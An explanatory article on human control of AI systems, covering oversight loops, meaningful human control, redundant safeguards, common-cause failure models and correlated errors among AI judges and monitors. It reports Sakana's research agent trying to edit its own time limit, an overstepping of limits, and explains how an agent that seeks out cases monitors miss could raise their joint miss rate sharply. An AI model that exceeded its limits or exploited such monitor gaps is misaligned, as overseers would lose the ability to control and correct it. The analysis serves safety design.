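# Independent oversight, parallel safeguards and transparent design for keeping AI under human control

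## What does it mean for people to control an AI system?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to limit, direct or stop an AI system before or while it acts. Developers build in permissions, fixed limits, approval steps and shutdown switches, and companies and governments add rules, inspections and investigations. Much of this approach comes from aviation, nuclear power and weapons, where people have long had to supervise automatic machinery. AI is harder to supervise because its workings are opaque, its behaviour can drift over time, and it now carries out whole tasks rather than only answering questions.

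An AI agent works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The user supplies a goal, a language model turns the goal into a plan, and a layer of software executes the plan by running code, changing files or logging in to accounts. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user delegates decisions as well as work, since nobody has told the agent which steps to take. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. A time limit gives people little control over an agent that can change it.

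Developers often use a monitor, which is a program or AI model that reviews another system's actions and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. Some monitors also read the system's chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that laws and company policies often use interchangeably. Control acts directly on what the system does, before or during operation, to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and management, and it aims to detect a failure, repair the damage, or give somebody a reason to prevent the next one. A bank exercises control when it blocks a suspicious payment, and oversight when it finds the fraud the next morning and reverses the payment. Oversight is good enough in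 that case because banks can reverse payments, but it is not enough when the harm cannot be undone, as in a plane crash.

Whether a person oversees a system or is one of its controls depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad parts. The inspector oversees the system if it includes only the machines, but is one of its controls if it includes the whole plant. They accept either description, provided that managers say which one they mean and how the arrangement is supposed to work. Similarly, if a model's written reasoning filters out a forbidden answer before the user sees it, they count the reasoning as a control inside the system, so they would attribute a forbidden answer that gets through to a failure of that control.

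Oversight can help prevent harm, but only through control. An anomaly detector that alerts an engineer prevents harm only if the engineer can then step in, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, does so only if someone fixes the flaws they find.

The definition of control matters when an inspector has to enforce a law. The European Union's AI Act has an article on "human oversight" that covers both a stop button and a state of mind, the overseers' awareness of their own tendency to trust the machine. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the same article as requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase with its own history. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, and can test the review of past decisions by planting known errors in the records and counting how many the reviewers find and correct. But an inspector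 can't measure compliance with a duty of "effective oversight" unless the law specifies which of these it means, against which failures and how quickly.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards virtually any set-up could count as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that its arrangement was the best available. Clearer terms would solve only part of the problem, they argue, because it is hard to measure whether an overseer "understands" a system's limits, and no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They still think tests are possible. Researchers could have overseers watch a system for a set period and record which errors they catch and whether they override the right outputs. Such studies need expertise and money, may not carry over from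 one workplace to another, and may need repeating after every update. A checklist is cheaper, but it confirms only things like whether a stop button exists and whether somebody attended the training. The difficulty therefore lies more in how the law is written than in what it aims for, which becomes testable once someone specifies what the overseer must catch and must be able to do about it.

### The oversight loop

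That specification in effect describes an oversight loop, a complete path from observing a system, through a judgement, to the power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the judgement into two steps, so overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The overseers then observe how the intervention changed the system's behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

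One of their cases is a hospital that uses an AI tool to help read CT scans of the head. The tool marks areas of suspected bleeding, attaches a probability and moves urgent scans up the queue. A radiologist completes the loop by examining the scan as well as the marks, weighing them against the patient's history, and signing the report or changing it.

Now suppose the hospital saves time by showing the radiologist only the scans that the tool has marked. The radiologist never sees a bleed that the tool misses, so their skill and authority can't help. Or the radiologist might see every scan but have so little time that agreeing with the tool becomes a habit. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Or the radiologist might spot the mistake after the software has already sent the report, with no way to recall it.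 In each case, a doctor is nominally in charge, but the patient gets whatever diagnosis the tool produced. Gaube and colleagues write of an "illusion of control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists: multiply coverage by detection by remediation. Say that reviewers look at 90% of the tool's reports, recognise 80% of the errors in those, and correct half of the errors they recognise in time to help the patient. They put right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, or a little over a third of all errors. If any factor is zero, so is the product. The measure also shows where effort pays. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 45%, whereas correcting every recognised error in time would raise it to 72%. (These numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that errors are as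 common in the reports nobody reviews as in the others. If the unreviewed ones are the hard cases, the result is too rosy.)

Passi and Singh make much the same complaint about consumer products. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", because ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Both features let users intervene, but that is little use to someone who cannot tell when to do so. Passi and Singh hold that intervention also depends on knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, and controlling how it behaves.

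A single loop around a single scan also has a narrow view. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight, which in the radiology case look like this:

| Layer | What the overseers observe | Who judges | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One scan and the tool's marks on it | The reporting radiologist | Override the tool, change the report, seek a second opinion |
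| Systemic | Error patterns, clusters of overrides and incident reports, reviewed weekly or monthly | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Retrain the tool, restrict its use, suspend it |
| Compliance | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Compliance officers and regulators | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

(Gaube and colleagues call all of this oversight. Manheim and Homewood would file the radiologist's override under control.)

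The systemic layer can find problems that the radiologist cannot. A tool that does slightly worse on one group of patients may look fine on individual scans but show a pattern of errors over six months of records. However, the layers depend on one another, so against some mistakes they are closer to one safeguard than three. Safety teams look for clusters of overrides, which occur only when a radiologist disagrees with the tool, and regulators rely partly on reports from the other two layers. If radiologists have got used to accepting a particular mistake, it can pass through all three layers until something from outside, such as a patient's negligence claim, reveals it.

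### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase's prominence to Article 36, a British campaign group that from 2013 pressed for such control over every individual attack. Campaigners stressed the word "meaningful" because a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, takes part in the attack but does not meaningfully control it. Many states were more receptive to the phrase than to an outright ban, partly because it allowed some autonomous functions and did not require them to define autonomy. It also allowed states to interpret "meaningful human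 control" in different ways.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control precisely, starting from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that the person can accept as their own. They applied the theory to machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

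Tracking requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons and the facts those reasons depend on. This means the behaviour would have changed to match if the reasons or facts had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies with great success, but relied on snow in the background because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and no amount of testing on similar photographs would have exposed the fault.

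Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A weapon's programmers might know its limits exactly but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Together the two groups have the understanding that tracing requires, but no single person has all of it, which leaves a gap in responsibility. The same could happen in hiring. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a tool that scores recorded interviews on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, and gives the employer no explanation of the scores. An employer who sets the pass mark is then making a decision with little understanding of what the scores mean.

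Neither condition requires a person to be operating the system when it acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, disagree and hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that careful planning under existing military procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, through design and preparation, but doubt that today's commanders have the understanding this requires. Preparation can include changing the surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still meet the tracking condition if planners give it a separate lane. Meaningful control does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore culpable.

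The theory is easier to state than to apply because it leaves open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough. Its authors say that both depend on the setting. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work in defence, driving and healthcare and finds that interpretations are diverging and that there is no general method for putting the idea into practice. Tracking and tracing are useful things to ask a designer about, but they don't set a standard that a regulator could use to pass or fail a system.

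### Overseers from outside

Most of the overseers so far work for the organisation that built or runs the system. In a 2016 opinion piece in the journal *PNAS*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that the dangers of faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for independent oversight, and he has modelled it on existing institutions. One form is review before use. In the Science Friday radio interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared this to a zoning board examining the plans for a house before construction. Another is continuous monitoring. Shneiderman (2017) gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in his lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability*. The last is investigation after a failure, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane, train and boat accidents in the United States.

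The slides also list what such bodies need: independence, the power to subpoena evidence, and powers to enforce their recommendations. These correspond to the parts of an oversight loop, since subpoenas let the body observe, independence protects its judgement, and enforcement lets it intervene. An investigator who must ask the company for its logs and can only publish advice can form a judgement, but has no guaranteed access to evidence and no power to intervene. A reviewer can refuse a system before it does any harm but cannot foresee everything it will do in use, while an investigator knows what went wrong but only after people have been harmed.

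Who should do the work is less settled. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) considers a new national board, existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, the large accounting firms, and insurers. These candidates differ in who pays them and what they can force a company to hand over, so they would not be equally independent.

Three design principles together try to meet these demands. Independent loops means having more than one complete oversight loop around a system, each with its own sources of information and its own judges, so that another loop can catch a mistake the radiologists have stopped noticing. Extra loops help less if they tend to fail together. Parallel systems are separate mechanisms that can each limit or stop the AI, so that if one fails, another still works. Transparent construction means building the AI so that people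 can inspect why it acts as it does. They could then find out that a classifier relies on snow before it mislabels a husky.

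## How much safety does a second, separate safeguard add?

Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in ten, and the developer adds a second with the same miss rate. Either can stop the system by itself. If the second monitor catches nine-tenths of what the first one misses, only one dangerous action in a hundred gets past both, and a third monitor would make it one in a thousand. In general, if each of n safeguards misses a fault with probability p and their failures are independent, all of them miss it with probability pⁿ. By this formula, six such monitors would miss only one action in a million, so even mediocre safeguards look excellent when there are enough of them.

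Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Monitors from different companies, running on different computers, can still miss the same actions, and the formula then overstates how much safety the second monitor adds.

More safeguards also mean more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, two of them stop nearly 10% and three about 14%. Engineers can instead require two of the three monitors to agree before stopping an action. This cuts false alarms to 0.7% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 0.1% to 2.8%. Two monitors that can each stop an action alone would let through only 1%.

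### The beta-factor model

A power cut can silence every monitor in a building at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several safeguards together, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a share β (beta) of each safeguard's failures come from causes that hit all the safeguards, and that the remaining failures are independent. The chance that all n miss is then about

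β·p + ((1 − β)·p)ⁿ

The first term covers shared failures, and the second is the chance that every safeguard fails separately at the same time. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, two safeguards miss 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or about 1.8%, compared with 1% if they failed independently.

| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
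| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Extra copies shrink only the second term, so the right-hand column can't fall below β·p, which is 1% here. A single safeguard has a miss rate of p, so copying it can reduce misses by at most a factor of 1/β, which is ten here.

With two of these safeguards in place, halving β lowers the miss rate from 1.8% to 1.4%, adding a third copy lowers it to 1.1%, and halving p, so that each safeguard misses only one action in twenty, lowers it to 0.7%. This comparison ignores what each option would cost. A third copy removes a smaller share of the risk as the safeguards get better. If each fails only once in a thousand times, a pair would fail once in a million if their failures were independent, but with β still at 0.1 it fails about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from shared causes, so a third copy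 would reduce it by less than 1%.

### Measuring shared failures

Engineers can measure how often backups fail together if they have enough failures to count. Much of the data comes from nuclear power stations, which keep several pumps, valves and diesel generators for the same emergency job. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that in one group of motor-driven pumps about 1.1% of failures disable two pumps at once. The share is 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for faults of design or installation. Strainers, which keep debris out of the water, fail together much more readily than pumps do. American plants recorded about 33 common-cause failures a year in 1997–2001 and only about three a year in 2017–2020. This decline is good for safety, but it leaves less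 data for estimating how often equipment fails together.

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection, from countries that operate 202 reactors. It holds 2,197 events in which one cause impaired several pieces of equipment. In 173 of them every copy failed, and in another 267 at least two copies failed while others kept working. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, so it leaves out partial failures, and real copies can do somewhat better than its floor. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) therefore also lists finer models in its handbook, such as the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often two, three or more copies fail together.

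Two findings from the international data matter for AI. The main causes of complete failures were human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects. And among digital control systems, five of the ten recorded events disabled every copy, compared with about 8% of events overall. Ten events are too few to prove much, but there is good reason to expect this pattern, since identical programs given identical inputs fail together, whereas pumps wear out at different times. For a mistake in the program, β is 1, so running a second copy adds no protection.

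### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The natural remedy is to have different people write the program separately. In N-version programming, N teams work from one specification, their programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. By the 1980s, engineers had put variants of this idea into service. Two different programs controlled the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when their two programs gave different results.

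The case for multi-version programming rested on the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results for each case. The students could consult any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

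Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases, which they estimated to equal about twenty years of use. They compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure on a case if any of its 241 results was wrong or the program crashed.

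Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

To see whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and worked out how often programs would fail together if they were independent. The probability that none fails on a given case is

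P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does, the probability that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If these programs failed independently, that would happen in about 127 cases in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

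Some pairs did far worse than that. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures in the whole experiment would have been less than one. The Irvine program was useless as a check on the Virginia program, even though its author worked on the other side of the country.

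About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding by the computer can make the cosine comparison give the wrong answer in borderline cases. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0°, and forgot that 180° also counts. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification that would explain either mistake. In questionnaires, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Experience did not help much either, since the programmer who had worked longest on real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

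### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that separate work does not guarantee independent failures. They write θ(x) for the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

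P(both fail) = p² + σ²

where p is the average of θ and σ² is its variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The failures are independent only if σ² is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think this unlikely in most applications, and they point out that anyone who multiplies failure rates together is assuming it, knowingly or not. Low failure rates don't help. Very reliable programs can still be far from independent if their few failures fall on the same few inputs.

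The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two monitors misses 55% of dangerous actions in hard cases and 5% in easy ones (these numbers are invented). Each monitor misses 10% overall, as before, and within each kind of case they fail independently. Yet the share of dangerous actions that both miss is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%, over three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all of these shared misses are in hard cases.

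Eckhardt and Lee worked through several examples of majority voting. In one, a single program fails on average on two inputs in 10,000, and the aim is a failure rate below one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough, but their model requires seventeen. In another, no number of versions brings the failure rate below five in a million, because on some inputs at least half of all programmers make mistakes. Adding versions can even raise the failure rate, since a larger vote reproduces the majority's mistake more reliably. Safeguards that can each stop the system alone avoid the problem of a mistaken majority, but their combined failure rate still can't fall below the share of cases that every available safeguard would miss.

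### The argument over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming did not accept the result. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, whom Knight and Leveson quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the programming process "casual", considered 200 entry tests too few, and thought the task too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA study with stricter rules for the programmers. Its six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

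Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and never tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and this joint failure is what defeats a voter. They also argued that the UCLA teams' 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, so their programs differed mainly in style. Knight and Leveson defended the quality of their own programs, which had failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

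A replication is more persuasive than any of these replies. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 test cases. The programmers had followed a method close to the one UCLA recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, the group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt et al., 1989), also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

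As critics pointed out, the programs were small and students had written them. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs. But nobody had shown that professionals share fewer mistakes, and Knight and Leveson suspected that they share more, since students probably make more random errors.

Extra versions still reduced failures in the experiment. On average, a single program failed on seven cases in 10,000, while three programs voting together failed on 0.4 in 10,000, an improvement of about seventeen times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Whether a seventeenfold improvement is enough depends on the job, and on whether spending the same money on better testing of one program would have achieved more. Few of the experiments included that comparison.

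When a system must almost never fail, experiments cannot show whether its safeguards fail independently. American aviation rules in effect allow a critical aircraft system about one failure in a billion hours, and a test would have to run for more than 100,000 years to expect a single failure at that rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers cannot confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

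Cost used to be the other major obstacle, because writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again, now that language models write code cheaply. But the extra versions are still only useful if they fail in different ways, and different language models make many of the same errors.

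### A safeguard removed and a safeguard added

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous without the target in place. On the earlier Therac-20, separate hardware interlocks physically prevented the strong beam from firing without the target. The Therac-25's designers left out these interlocks and relied on the same software that set up the beam. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the software could register only part of the correction and fire the strong beam without the target.

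The Therac-20's software contained the same fault as the Therac-25's, but on the Therac-20 it blew fuses and harmed nobody. The hardware interlocks had hidden the fault and made the software seem safer than it was. A clean record for two safeguards together is poor evidence of how either would perform alone, so it is a poor reason to remove one.

On the F-16 fighter, engineers added a safeguard instead. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in a tight turn, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which briefly takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it is about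 to hit the ground. According to Defence Blog, the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. Under one of the design rules listed by Air Combat Command, it should act only when necessary to prevent a collision.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee pilot who passed out in flight and survived because the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flew the recovery. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler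 jets.

Auto GCAS works well as a second safeguard because the forces that make a pilot black out do not affect a computer. For other faults, it is hardly separate. The laboratory describes it as a software update, and it relies on the same engine and control surfaces as the pilot, so it cannot help if those fail. A single value of β for "the safeguards" can mislead because two safeguards can be independent for one kind of fault but fail together under another.

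### What two safeguards can share

One way to check whether two safeguards are independent is to list what they have in common and ask, for each item, what single event would defeat both.

| What they share | How one fault gets past both |
|---|---|
| Data | A radiologist who sees only the scans that an AI tool has marked cannot catch a bleed that the tool missed |
| Design | Two programs that both forget the 180° case give the same wrong answer |
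| Staff | A technician who has misunderstood the procedure sets both alarms wrongly |
| Power supply | Two monitors stop when their data centre loses electricity |
| Authority | One manager, or one stolen administrator password, can switch both off |
| Incentives | Two review teams whose bonuses depend on the release date both let a warning pass |

Shared power supplies are the easiest links to check because they appear on a wiring diagram. Other physical links can still be missed. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. Shared staff, authority and incentives are harder to find, since two teams can use different software in different buildings and still answer to the same executive. Many of the worst nuclear failures came from human actions, so these human links deserve at least as much attention as the wiring.

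Some dependencies are too strong to represent with a beta factor. Ma and colleagues distinguish redundant copies of a digital controller failing together from a single controller failing and causing several systems that depend on it to fail. They would leave the second case out of the statistics and put the dependency directly into the plant model. The same applies to two AI monitors that rely on one logging service. There is no need to estimate the probability that a logging failure would affect both, because both lose their input if the service stops.

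Using separate teams doesn't automatically produce useful differences, as the 27 programs showed. Knight and Leveson recommend looking for ways that several parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them, as hardware engineers already do. For an AI system, one safeguard could check the agent's written reasoning and another only its network traffic, with different people in charge of each, although this costs more than running the same monitor twice.

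### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Unlike machine faults, AI agents can adapt to safeguards. A valve's corrosion does not depend on whether the backup valve is out for maintenance, but an agent may try one route after another until it finds one that nothing blocks, as when Sakana AI's research agent tried to extend its own time limit. This takes persistence but not necessarily any intent to deceive. Training can have a similar effect over many runs if it rewards behaviour that the safeguards fail to catch. People who want to misuse a system also look for gaps.

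Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for radar echoes. In the example with easy and hard cases, two monitors missed 3.25% of dangerous actions when one case in ten was hard. If an agent finds the hard cases and keeps to them, the same two monitors miss 0.55², or about 30%, an increase that tests on random cases would not reveal. Adding a third monitor of the same kind would reduce the miss rate only to about 17%.

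AI developers also have much less data than the nuclear industry. The international nuclear database covers more than 209,000 "group-years" (a group-year is one set of matching components tracked for one year), but only 59 of these are for digital control systems. A developer who replaces a model every few months may change both p and β each time, long before anyone has seen enough failures to estimate either.

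AI safeguards often have a harder task, too. Auto GCAS has to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, and there is a definite answer within seconds. A safeguard for an AI agent may have to judge whether a change to a shared file is sabotage, a mistake or what the user wanted, and even an expert may be unsure. The agent's writing can also mislead a monitor that reads it, a problem Auto GCAS doesn't have with terrain.

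Many engineered systems have a safe state they can fall back on when something fails. A train can wait at a red signal, and the Airbus A310 could land without its automatic slats and flaps. An AI agent may have no such state in the middle of a task. Stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system might do more harm than letting it finish, so a second safeguard there needs to be able to restore the old records as well as stop the agent.

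A β estimated from random faults is therefore probably too optimistic for a system that can search for gaps. A developer can get a better estimate by hiring testers who know how both safeguards work and counting how often they get past both in a single attempt. Testing each safeguard alone and multiplying the results would assume that the safeguards fail independently, which was not true of the 27 programs.

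## Can one AI system be an independent check on another?

Developers use AI to watch AI because people cannot review everything that busy agents write and do. Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model that grades or checks other systems' output. In tests reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a judge called Jev gave about 5,000 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other texts in 29 seconds for six cents. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 16 minutes and cost about $20, still far less than paying people.

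A cheap reviewer is only useful if it catches mistakes that the other system makes. Language models may share mistakes, as the 27 programs did, because they learn from much of the same text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both accept it with probability

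p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in ten, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that both miss from 1% to 3.7%. With ρ = 1 the second monitor adds nothing. (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reaches the same end point from the beta-factor model.)

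Some companies' designs make shared errors especially harmful. If software calls a person only when two models disagree, nobody reviews the cases where both make the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) calls this a total loss of oversight, which is worse than a judge giving a somewhat inaccurate grade.

### Measuring shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, pairs did so 60% of the time. If they had picked independently and at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

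Agreement this far above chance has a shared cause, but the cause may lie in the question rather than in the models. If one wrong option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 20% and 10%, two models that err independently will still give the same wrong answer in 54% of the cases where both are wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs applies here too. The source of the agreement doesn't change whether the second model catches the error, but it does affect the remedy, since buying the second model from another company won't fix a misleading question.

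Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they were unrelated. In the 71-model set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company.

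They also simulated a job market in which each firm ranks applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviews the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3% who would get none if the firms decided independently.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that would not rise merely because models get better. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

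κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5, which is half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ.

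Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare nine judges with 39 models whose answers the judges marked. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from Meta as 67% correct. The researchers also compared mistakes between models from different developers, using 130 models in total, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The tests were mostly multiple-choice, and the correlations don't establish why the mistakes converge.

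### What has changed in newer models

Researchers have since repeated this kind of test on newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven makers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics turns that into a number of independent votes:

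9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote was right on 72% of items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Panels of ten people were more independent, with the equivalent of four to six independent votes, although Kohli estimated that figure from pooled answers, not actual panels.

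Rao and Callison-Burch tested models from autumn 2026 and found that AI judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Unlike an ordinary language model, Jev writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. When they gave the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors to judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, 96% of the verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. The companies' more expensive models repeated Jev's wrong answers at a similar rate. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because human raters disagreed with each other on most of the items that had several raters.

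In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems worked through 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed eleven of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. If a hospital had used one of these systems to check another, the check would not have caught that fracture.

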